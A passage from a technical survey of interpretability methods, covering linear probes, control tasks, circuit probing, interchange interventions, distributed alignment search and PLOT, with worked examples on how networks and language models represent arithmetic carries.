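$$P(v = k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_m e^{w_m \cdot h + b_m}}.$$

A probe's form has to suit the way the network stores the variable. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) predicts a model's numerical results from its activations. A probe that fits a straight line does poorly. One that treats each possible digit as a separate class reaches about 92% accuracy, and one that places digits on a circle reaches about 85%.

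These methods don't identify which neurons matter, because they can give some weight to every neuron. Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to $k$ neurons, but a layer of 512 neurons has about 288 billion subsets of five, too many to test individually. A faster approach is to score each neuron separately and keep the best ones. This fails if one neuron holds $c + s$ and another holds only $s$, which is uncorrelated with $c$. The ranking drops the second neuron, even though subtracting it from the first would give $c$ exactly.

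Gurnee and colleagues instead train a probe on many neurons, discard those with the smallest weights, and repeat until $k$ are left. For small $k$, they also use an algorithm that finds a provably optimal subset. To save time, though, both methods first discard neurons whose average activation barely differs between the classes. This step would again remove the neuron for $s$.

Randomly chosen neurons can also be good predictors. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) detects false statements by language models and compares its selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. Selection helps when the probe is limited to a handful of neurons, but a few hundred random ones recover much of the signal.

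### Two early searches in arithmetic

Linear probes can help decide which of two algorithms a network uses. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained recurrent networks with 15 hidden units to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). A recursive algorithm works out each bracket separately, so after reading the 3 it holds 2 − 3 = −1. A cumulative algorithm keeps a running total for the whole expression and holds 5 − (2 − 3) = 6 at that point.

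Linear probes were trained to predict the intermediate values of the cumulative and recursive algorithms from the hidden states of the best network. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The cumulative algorithm clearly fits better, but the network doesn't follow it exactly. The probes did badly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and the totals they predicted changed smoothly where the algorithm's totals jump.

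In *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) went on to change the activations. They trained a six-layer transformer on 190,000 equations with up to five additions or subtractions, such as (154 − 38) − (290 − 67). It solved new equations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9988. For each layer, they joined the activations at all positions into one vector, used PCA to find ten components, and correlated each component with each value in equations of the form $a-(b-c)$.

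The second component in layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with $b$, which is one of the input numbers, although Matsumoto and colleagues count it as an intermediate value. The difference $b - c$ would be more informative about the algorithm, because the network has to compute it. If the three numbers are independent, $b$ and $b - c$ have a correlation of 0.71, and the component's correlation with $b - c$ can't exceed 0.85. The main result therefore shows where the network keeps an input but doesn't show how it subtracts.

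To test whether the network uses the component, they multiplied the activations' share along that direction by a factor $r$:

$$H' = H + (r-1)(p^\top H)\,p.$$

For 617 − (555 − 602), the network's answer moved from 664 to values between about 200 and 1,000. With the other two numbers fixed, these answers correspond to values of $b$ between about 1,019 and 219. Matsumoto and colleagues could therefore predict the component's strength for each $b$. They compared these predictions with its actual strength when they changed $b$ in the equation itself, and found a correlation of 0.986 and an $R^2$ of 0.687. The predicted and actual strengths rise and fall together, but the lower $R^2$, which also counts errors of scale, shows that they don't agree exactly.

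In layer 4, the best component for $b$ still had a correlation of 0.81, but the $R^2$ of the predictions was about −10,600. The network apparently makes little use of this direction, which the correlation alone would not have revealed. However, the test can't show which number the intervention altered, because the answer is $a - b + c$, which rises by 6 whether $a$ goes up by 6 or $b$ goes down by 6.

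### When the probe does the computing

Hupkes and colleagues took an accurate probe as a sign that the network computes the variable. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raised what became the main objection. If the activations still contain the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any function of it, even one the network doesn't compute.

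Even a linear probe can do this for some variables. In the adder, the carry out of position $k$ is 1 exactly when

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} 2^i (a_i + b_i) \ge 2^{k+1}.$$

Each carry is 1 exactly when a weighted sum of the input bits reaches a threshold, so a linear probe can read every carry from the eight input bits with 100% accuracy. Perfect accuracy on a hidden layer is therefore no evidence that the network computed the carries. For XOR bits such as $s_2$, a linear probe on the input bits is right at most 75% of the time, so if a linear probe reads $s_2$ perfectly from a hidden layer, the network must have done some of the computation.

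Hewitt and Liang's solution was the control task, which measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. They tested probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

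| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe memorises much better than the linear one but does no better at the real task, which is a good argument for simple probes. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also raised selectivity on the part-of-speech task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help, though it was then the most popular way to keep probes simple.

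Researchers have since adapted control tasks to other kinds of data. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values of continuous variables and reports $1 - E/E_{\text{control}}$, where $E$ is the probe's error on the real values and $E_{\text{control}}$ is its error on the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all states at the same position in a text the same random label, because position alone can predict the real labels.

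The method assumes that the activations hold no information about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. The probe that was most selective in the paper's other tests reached 74% on random tags. Activations that identify a word also identify its random tag, so a high control score may come from the activations rather than the probe.

Control tasks also fail to detect the problem with the carry. Suppose a researcher assigns a random bit to each of the adder's 256 inputs. A linear probe on the eight input bits will get little more than half of these random bits right, but it will get the carry right every time. The probe is therefore highly selective, even though the network hasn't computed anything. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the property. The input bits do encode the carry, but encoding a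 property is much weaker than computing it. Testing on held-out inputs has the same limitation. It detects a probe that has memorised its examples, but a probe that has learned the rule for the carry will also get new inputs right.

A better comparison is to train the same probe on the network's inputs, or on a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. It gets its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If $B$ random copies give probe scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the trained network gives $T$, the p-value is

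$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained language model BERT, but they weren't significantly more accurate at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly more accurate only at the middle layers. Where a layer was no better than the random copies, the probe's accuracy owes little to training, though the layer may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input words. For the adder's carry, the comparison would correctly show no gain over the input bits, but it couldn't show whether a later layer computes the carry. That requires a method for examining what the network does with the bits.

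### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, look for the weights that compute a variable. They trained a one-layer transformer on $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. Since $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, the network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference.

Circuit probing tests one variable in one block of the network at a time:

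1. It freezes the weights and attaches an on-off switch to each column of the block's weight matrices. (Lepori and colleagues call these columns neurons.)
2. It adjusts the switches by gradient descent until the block's outputs point in similar directions for inputs that share a value of the variable, and in different directions for inputs that don't. The switches start out as dials between 0 and 1 and become sharper during training.
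3. A small penalty for every open switch removes weights that don't help. If no choice of weights groups the outputs correctly, all the switches tend to close.
4. To check the result, it stores one output vector for each value and assigns held-out inputs to the nearest one.
5. Finally, it removes the selected weights from the full network and measures the damage.

An ordinary probe adds new weights that can do some computing of their own. Circuit probing can only switch existing weights off, and the final check compares distances, so it has much less room to invent the variable. For $a^2 - b^2$, the attention block gave these results:

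| Variable | Circuit probe | Linear probe | Network's accuracy without the selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 99% | 100% | 0.8% |
| $-b^2$ | 99% | 100% | 0.9% |
| $a+b$ | 1% | 0% | 100% (none selected) |
| $a-b$ | 1% | 0% | 100% (none selected) |

Both kinds of probe indicate that the network squares and subtracts, but the circuit probe gives much stronger evidence for the squares. A linear probe could read $a^2$ from a copy of $a$, because the network represents each number as a vector with 128 coordinates, which is enough for the probe to learn an arbitrary table for 113 numbers. The circuit probe would score about 50% on a circuit that only copied $a$, because two numbers usually share a square, such as 2 and 111, and the check stores an example for only one of them. Its score of 99% means that the block groups such pairs together.

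Lepori and colleagues confirmed the result in two other ways. Swapping the value of $a^2$ or $-b^2$ inside the network produced the predicted answer at least 98% of the time, compared with 1% for the sum and difference. The trained network learned $a^2$ faster than an untrained one and $a + b$ more slowly, the kind of evidence Morrison prefers.

A second network, which computes $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, shows that a linear probe can be badly misleading. The network does not need $b^2$, yet a linear probe decodes it with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scores 54.9%, close to the 50% that a mere copy would score. The linear probe also decodes $a^2$ perfectly from almost the start of training, whereas circuit probing shows $a^2$ forming gradually, with accuracy passing 90% before epoch 10,000. The network does not generalise to new inputs until about epoch 17,500.

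The removal step is less convincing. The circuits for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ each contain about 53% of the parameters, and deleting that many would probably ruin most networks. In the $a^2 + b$ network, removing the supposed circuit for the unused $b^2$ also destroyed performance. Lepori and colleagues used a better control when they looked for grammatical number in the language model GPT-2. Removing the circuit made the model worse at telling singular from plural, while removing random sets of parameters of the same size did not. They also warn that circuit probing can't prove a variable is absent or replace one value of a variable with another.

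### Probes in later work on arithmetic

Linear probes remain the standard first step. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trains 896 of them to follow the inputs and intermediate results of a single seven-step task. Researchers now expect other tests alongside probe accuracy. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reads the difference between two numbers at one position with an $R^2$ close to 1. It then shows that the same method fails at another position, and intervenes on the activations to see whether the model uses the value.

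A probe can predict the researcher's chosen variable accurately even when the network represents a different one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, and their probe read the incoming carry from its last layer with 96.8% accuracy. However, the activations seem to represent a continuous quantity whose whole-number part is the carry. States where this quantity is 0.9 lie closer to the states for a carry of 1 than states where it is 0.1 do. A probe for the carry alone would have found only a whole number, because that is what it was trained to predict.

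In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) do not choose a variable in advance. They train a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation, then look for what these inputs have in common. In a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, they found that an activation usually holds the two digits of a column separately. But it may hold only their sum when the tens digits add up to 9, in which case any carry from the ones column passes through to the hundreds.

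Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, using two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They split the usual claim into four: a probe can read the variable, its values form a particular shape, the shape belongs to this variable and not to a related one, and the model's answer depends on it. Across models, layers and variables, their probes could read the variable in 89% of cases.

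To decide which variable a shape belongs to, they removed the directions of a list of related variables, much as partial correlation removes $a_0$, and fitted the shape again. In 81% of 1,330 cases the evidence for the shape did not grow, so they counted the shape as inherited from the related variables. Carries and answer digits had no shape of their own in any of the 217 cases that involved them. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests.

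These numbers don't rule out that the models use carries. Kumar and colleagues looked only at the equals sign, and they counted a variable as inherited if the model stores it as a sum of the related variables' representations. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7, so they expected the last digit to fail the ownership test, and it did in every case. Ownership also made almost no difference to use, since removing a shape affected the models' answers in 41% of the cases where the variable owned it and 42% where it did not.

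## Testing a candidate by swapping activations

Matsumoto and colleagues tested whether a network uses a direction by stretching the activations along it, which can produce values that no input would. An interchange intervention instead replaces the activations at a site with those from a second input, so the site only takes values that occur in normal use. The researcher can make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives an exact prediction for the network's output.

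### One swap on the adder

Call the two inputs the base $b$ and the source $s$. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the source, notes the value of the variable $V$, and then runs the base with $V$ fixed at that value. In the network, they do the same with the activations at the site $S$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in a test set $D$ for which the two outputs agree:

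$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, and the term in the sum is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the base is 1 + 1, the source is 0 + 0, and the variable is the adder's first carry, $c_0$. In the base, $d_0 = 0$ and $c_0 = 1$, so $d_1 = 1$ and the answer is 10 in binary, or 2. In the source, $c_0 = 0$. Putting this value into the base leaves $d_0$ unchanged but makes $d_1 = 0$, so the algorithm's output becomes 0. To test a neuron, the researcher records its activation on 0 + 0, runs the network on 1 + 1 with the neuron fixed at that activation, and checks whether the output changes from 2 to 0.

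This pair isn't a very strict test, because 0 is also the correct answer to 0 + 0, so a site that holds the whole answer would pass too. Other sources for the same base, 1 + 1, can tell the two apart:

| Source | Its carry $c_0$ | Predicted output | Output if the site has no effect | Output if the site holds the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
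| 3 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A site with no effect passes only the test with 3 + 1, and a site that holds the whole answer passes only the test with 0 + 0.

### Sensitivity and invariance

A single IIA figure can be misleading if the variable often has the same value in both inputs. In the four-bit adder, $c_0$ is 1 for a quarter of inputs, so it differs in $2 \times 1/4 \times 3/4 = 3/8$ of random pairs. In the other 5/8, the predicted output is the base's normal answer. A neuron that does nothing therefore has an IIA of 62.5%.

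*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) avoids this by reporting two scores. Sensitivity is the IIA on pairs where the variable changes, and invariance is the IIA on pairs where it stays the same. The useless neuron has a sensitivity of 0 and an invariance of 1, so the average of its two scores is 0.5 however often the carry changes. The paper points out that earlier work mixed the two kinds of pair, which makes the earlier scores harder to interpret.

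### Trying neurons and learning masks

The simplest search swaps each neuron in turn and keeps the one with the highest IIA. Searching every group of neurons takes much more computation, since a layer of 16 neurons has 65,535 possible groups. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* uses a baseline that searches only windows of adjacent neurons, and a layer of 16 has 136 of these. But neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two neurons that hold a variable together could easily be at opposite ends.

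A learned mask avoids listing the groups. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give each neuron a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and mix the activations of the two inputs:

$$h'_i = (1-m_i)\,h_i(b) + m_i\,h_i(s).$$

Gradient descent adjusts the dials until the network's output after the mixing matches the algorithm's output after the swap. Training gradually pushes each dial to one end or the other, so each neuron ends up either swapped or left alone. The network's weights don't change. The same method can choose among principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

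Sometimes no group of neurons works. The 2023 paper illustrates this with a tiny network that computes the AND of two bits. With rounded weights, its two neurons are

$$H_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it outputs 1 if $H_1 + H_2$ is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches this threshold, with a sum of 1.88, so the network is always right.

With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping the first bit makes the algorithm compute 1 AND 1, which is 1. Swapping $H_1$ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays 0. Swapping only $H_2$ also fails. Swapping both neurons gives the right output for this pair, but it also copies the second bit, so it fails when the source is (1, 0).

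The first bit is still there, because $0.94H_1 + 0.34H_2$ equals $x_1$. If the researcher swaps the activations along this direction and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged, the network passes every test. The weights had rotated the two bits by 20 degrees, so a researcher who looked only at individual neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't store its inputs separately.

### Distributed alignment search

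Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds such directions by gradient descent. For one variable it works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of directions $k$.
2. The search starts with $k$ random directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, as the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. For each pair of inputs, it swaps the activations only along these directions:

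$$h' = h(b) + QQ^\top\big(h(s) - h(b)\big).$$

4. It runs the rest of the network from $h'$ and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction $y^*(b,s)$, using the loss

$$L(Q) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_N\big(y^*(b,s) \mid h'\big).$$

5. It adjusts $Q$ to reduce the loss, keeping the columns at right angles. The network's weights stay fixed.

The matrix $QQ^\top$ projects the difference between the two inputs' activations onto the subspace. Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base. The loss depends only on the output, so we don't need to know beforehand which activation represents a carry of 1.

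In DAS, researchers have to find the number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which learns this number with a mask over the rotated coordinates.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* mainly tested DAS on a network that decides whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$ for four objects. The inputs (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give "true", while (A, B, C, C) gives "false". The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether $w = x$ and whether $y = z$. The network had three layers of 16 ReLU neurons and solved the task perfectly.

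In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one direction per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The best windows of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neurons closest to the DAS directions reached 0.73. In the third layer, DAS was at chance, so the network had apparently combined the two variables by then. These scores come from the pairs that DAS was trained on, so they are probably a little too high.

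Even when a swap works perfectly, the site may hold only the variable's inputs rather than the variable itself. Suppose a layer in the adder keeps spare copies of $a_0$ and $b_0$ that later layers use only to compute the first carry. Swapping both copies then has the same effect as swapping the carry. To check for this, the paper trains a second rotation to recover the individual inputs from the subspace. In the equality network, this rotation did not recover the first object (an IIA of 0.51), so the network does store whether the two objects are equal.

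The language model BERT gave a different result on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00, but the second rotation split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97. BERT had stored the two words side by side at that point, not the relation between them.

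The paper also tests DAS on untrained networks that were only guessing. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much wider than the 16 inputs. The paper takes the small-network result as evidence that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure, but the wide-network result shows that the search can find something to exploit in a wide enough layer.

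### Matching variables by the effects of their swaps

DAS has to run separately for every variable, layer and number of directions. PLOT, short for progressive localization via optimal transport, searches for all the variables at once without gradient descent. It works because swapping different variables changes the output in different ways. In the adder, a change to $c_0$ always flips $d_1$ and never affects $d_0$, while a change to $c_1$ always flips $d_2$ and never affects $d_0$ or $d_1$. A neuron whose swap changes $d_0$ is therefore a poor candidate for either variable.

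Chang and colleagues turn this into four steps:

1. Swap each variable in the algorithm over many pairs of inputs and record how the output changes. This gives a list of numbers $u_i$ for variable $i$.
2. Swap each candidate site in the network on the same pairs and record the changes in a list $v_j$.
3. Match the lists by optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible.
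4. For each variable, take the $K$ sites with the largest weights and swap them together with an overall strength $\lambda$. One set of pairs determines $K$ and $\lambda$, and a new set measures the final IIA.

With $m$ variables and $n$ sites, the third step chooses weights $\Pi_{ij} \ge 0$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

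In practice, Chang and colleagues add a small penalty that spreads the weights out and makes the problem quick to solve. The last condition forces every site to receive the same total weight, even sites unrelated to any variable. This causes problems in large models, so Chang and colleagues relax the condition there and let irrelevant sites receive almost no weight. The search can also run in two stages, first choosing a layer or time step and then searching within it.

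Chang and colleagues trained ten networks on the equality task, again with three layers of 16 neurons, and used all 48 neurons as candidates. PLOT's average IIA was 0.993, and DAS's was 0.997. PLOT took 4 seconds. DAS took 184 seconds, much of it spent training 96 separate rotations for each network. In the run they show in detail, PLOT used six neurons for one variable and five for the other. The strengths were also 6 and 5, which averages out to a full swap of each neuron.

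This result differs from 2023, when plain neurons seemed to do badly on the same task. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but the main problem in 2023 was probably the use of windows of adjacent neurons. PLOT could instead pick any neurons from any layer and vary the strength of the swap.

**Addition.** In the second experiment, a recurrent network with 16 hidden neurons added two four-bit numbers. It output each sum bit before reading the next pair of bits, so it had to hold the carry. It got all 256 sums right. Each score below is the average of sensitivity and invariance over $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a site with no effect would get 0.5.

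| Search | What it swaps | IIA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT, one stage | Neurons | 0.767 | 24.6 |
| PLOT, two stages | Neurons | 0.792 | 20.1 |
| PLOT, one stage | Principal components | 0.900 | 24.7 |
| PLOT, two stages | Principal components | 0.936 | 20.4 |
| DAS at the steps PLOT chose | Learned directions | 0.991 | 15.2 |
| DAS at every step | Learned directions | 0.991 | 54.7 |

In one run, the two-stage search needed 1, 2 and 1 principal components for the three carries. With neurons, it needed 8, 16 and 8, so for the middle carry it swapped the entire hidden state. That swap doesn't isolate the carry, because it also changes the current sum bit, which the network reads from the same state. The carry seems to lie along one or two directions that involve many neurons.

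However, the search over neurons was more limited here than in the equality task, so a better group may exist. The search could combine at most four equal-sized blocks of adjacent neurons, so it never tried, for example, seven neurons scattered across the state.

The largest experiment used Google's language model Gemma-2 2B on multiple-choice questions from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The prompt contains a statement that a banana is yellow, a question about its colour and four options. The assumed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose yellow is the third option in the base, where the letters are A to D, and the second in the source, where they are H, T, P and X. Swapping in the source's position should change the answer from C to B, while swapping in its letter should change it to T.

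Chang and colleagues searched the model's 26 layers at the last word of the prompt. Each activation vector has 2,304 coordinates. The variable differs between the two members of every test pair.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 0.788 | 0.661 | 0.725 | 14 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| PLOT, two stages, neurons | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
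| PLOT, two stages, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| DAS in the layers PLOT chose | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| DAS in every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

PLOT is most useful here for choosing layers for DAS. This makes DAS 20 times faster but lowers its accuracy by about two points. On its own, PLOT barely outperforms a mask over principal components and takes more than four times as long. Optimal transport isn't essential. When Chang and colleagues ranked sites by IIA instead, the two-stage search over neurons reached 0.853, slightly better than the 0.833 in the table. However, another way of recording the effects raised PLOT to 0.862.

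Relaxing the condition on irrelevant sites improved the first stage's choice of layer for the position. Under the original condition, the first stage chose layer 6 in all five runs, and swapping that layer never gave the right answer. Under the relaxed condition, it chose layer 17 or 19, and swapping the whole layer gave the right answer about 70 to 78% of the time.

How well swapping neurons works, compared with swapping directions, depends on the network. In the equality network, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and a handful of neurons did almost as well as any subspace. Gemma's residual stream has no preferred axes of this kind. In one run, DAS needed 32 directions for the position, while PLOT used 512 neurons in the same layer. The recurrent network's non-linear functions also act on each neuron separately, but its carry was much easier to swap along principal components than in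 the neurons themselves. Meaningful axes allow a network to keep a variable in a few neurons, but training doesn't always produce that.

### The carry in language models

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare search methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs. One task is adding numbers of up to two digits, where the variable is the carry from the ones column to the tens column. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

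The benchmark tests each method at every layer. The table gives the IIA in percent at the best layer for the carry and, for comparison, for the position in the multiple-choice task. Llama-3.1 8B is a language model from Meta.

| Method | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 35 | 45 | 77 | 68 |
| Mask over neurons | 43 | 58 | 84 | 73 |
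| Mask over principal components | 44 | 56 | 81 | 74 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 44 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| DAS | 35 | 65 | 93 | 91 |

The best result for the carry was 44% in Gemma and 65% in Llama, compared with more than 90% for the position. DAS reached 97% in Gemma and 100% in Llama for the answer's letter. Mueller and colleagues describe the carry results as no better than chance in Gemma and as showing only faint signs of success in Llama.

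Even 65% overstates the evidence for a carry, because a site with no effect would still score about 25%. Half of the benchmark's pairs are random, and in about half of those the swap should change nothing. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) measured 26% for a random subspace.

The other half of the pairs always change the carry, but many sites could pass them for the wrong reason. In one pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Without its carry, 17 + 75 comes to 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a site that holds the tens digit of the answer would pass without holding any carry. Mueller and colleagues think DAS found such a site in Llama's middle layers, because the same search failed completely on random pairs. A site that passed every chosen pair and no random pair would still score 50%.

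They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a flat subspace can't capture. The models might instead store a continuous quantity like the one Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B. Swapping that quantity would change its fractional part as well as the carry, which could easily make the answer wrong. Gemma reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama treats a number of two or three digits as a single token. Mueller and colleagues think this explains most of the difference between the models.

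On the other tasks, masks over plain neurons did about as well as masks over principal components, and usually better than masks over autoencoder features. For the multiple-choice letter in Gemma, they reached 99%, compared with 66% in Chang and colleagues' experiment, probably because that experiment limited a site to at most half of the coordinates. Near the end of the model, the activation vector at the last word determines the answer, so a mask without such a limit can succeed by swapping nearly the whole vector.

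A public competition in 2025 tried to improve on these results, but only one team entered the part about locating variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. This helped with facts about cities, where the best IIA for a city's country in Llama rose from 64 to 79%. For the carry in Llama, the simpler of the team's two methods got 65%, the same as ordinary DAS, and there is no result for the other. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

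There has been almost no progress since. When Muratore and Mathis wrote their paper, the benchmark's official leaderboard had no entries for arithmetic. Their method reached 46% in Gemma and 64% in Llama. In Gemma, they also tried a more lenient test, which only checks whether the model ranks the sum that the swap predicts above the sum with the opposite carry. At one layer, this raised the score from 46% to 71%. The swap often shifts the ranking in the right direction, but the model then writes a number that is neither of the two sums. Chance on the lenient test is 50%, so 71% is only weak evidence of a carry.

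### Swaps without an executable algorithm

Every method so far needs a program that computes the correct output after a swap. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only this program's output. They replace the program with a researcher-written list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a researcher-written rule for how a swap should change the model's preference among them.

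For the carry in the base prompt 47 + 28, the possible answers are 75 with the carry and 65 without it. For a source prompt such as 30 + 41, they are 81 and 71. The method measures the probabilities the model gives to the two source answers. If nearly all the probability is on 71, the answer without a carry, then after the swap nearly all of the base's probability should be on 65. Gradient descent is used to find a subspace that achieves this, much as in DAS, but the target comes from the model's own probabilities rather than from a program. Any two prompts can serve as the base and source.

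For addition, this saves very little work because writing the list requires solving the sum, as Muratore and Mathis acknowledge, and the program for a carry is only a few lines long. It helps more with tasks where nobody can write the program. On the multiple-choice task, where the list is the four letters in order, their method did about as well as DAS when both had the same amount of training.

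They also tried it on four-option school science questions, about 80% of which Gemma-2 2B answers correctly. After a swap, the model gave the same answer it had given to the source question in 94.8% of 589 pairs. The advantage over a subspace trained on the correct answers was largest in the 111 pairs where the model had got the source question wrong. In these, the swap carried over the model's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the other subspace. This makes sense, because a swap copies what the model has computed, including its mistakes.

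With a list of answers, the researcher can also request a value directly, without copying activations from a source input. Muratore and Mathis trained a small controller that changes the activations inside the subspace to produce a requested answer. It succeeded for 95% of requests about the position but only 64% of requests about the carry, where chance is 50%.

The most informative test used new labels for the options. Subspaces for the position were trained on questions with capital letters, then swapped between questions with other labels. With lowercase letters in both questions, the model chose the source's position every time. When the source had the labels 1 to 4 and the base had capital letters, the swap worked in 92 to 96% of cases. The subspace therefore holds the position rather than a particular letter. But when the source had capital letters and the base had digits, the swap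 worked in less than half of cases, even though the model answers 95% of questions with digits correctly. With digits as labels, the model must get at least part of its answer from outside the subspace, which the original tests with letters could not have revealed.

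## When a match or a successful swap misleads

A swap that changes the output as the algorithm predicts is better evidence than a correlation. But a swap can succeed even in a network that doesn't hold the variable, and researchers have found several ways this can happen.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

The alignment map in DAS, which turns activations into the coordinates to be swapped, is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a match doesn't require a rotation, and ask what happens if the map $\phi$ can be any function that has an inverse. A swap then becomes

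$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h(s))_V,\ \phi(h(b))_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where the coordinates assigned to the variable $V$ come from the source $s$ and all the others from the base $b$.

They prove that with this much freedom, a researcher can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, as with texts or digital images.
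- Every layer is input-injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations there.
- Every layer is output-surjective, meaning that for each possible answer, some activations in that layer make the rest of the network give it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
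- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost always satisfy input-injectivity, if one ignores rounding. It may look like the weakest of these assumptions because a layer that holds only the total of two numbers, for example, violates it.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. For the four-bit adder, with one coordinate assigned to the carry $c_0$, it works like this:

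1. The map gives every coordinate a code for the whole input. This is possible because there are only 256 inputs and a coordinate can take infinitely many values.
2. The coordinate for $c_0$ now identifies the input, so a look-up table can convert it into the carry.
3. After a swap, this coordinate has the source's code and the others have the base's. No input produces that mixture, so $\phi^{-1}$ can turn it into any activations the researcher likes.
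4. The researcher picks activations that make the network give the predicted answer. For the base 1 + 1 and the source 0 + 0, these are any activations that lead to 0. Output-surjectivity guarantees that they exist.

The swap then succeeds for all 65,280 pairs of different inputs, but only because the map contains the answers. A probe that computes the carry from the input bits has the same weakness, but unlike the probe, the map also passes the intervention test.

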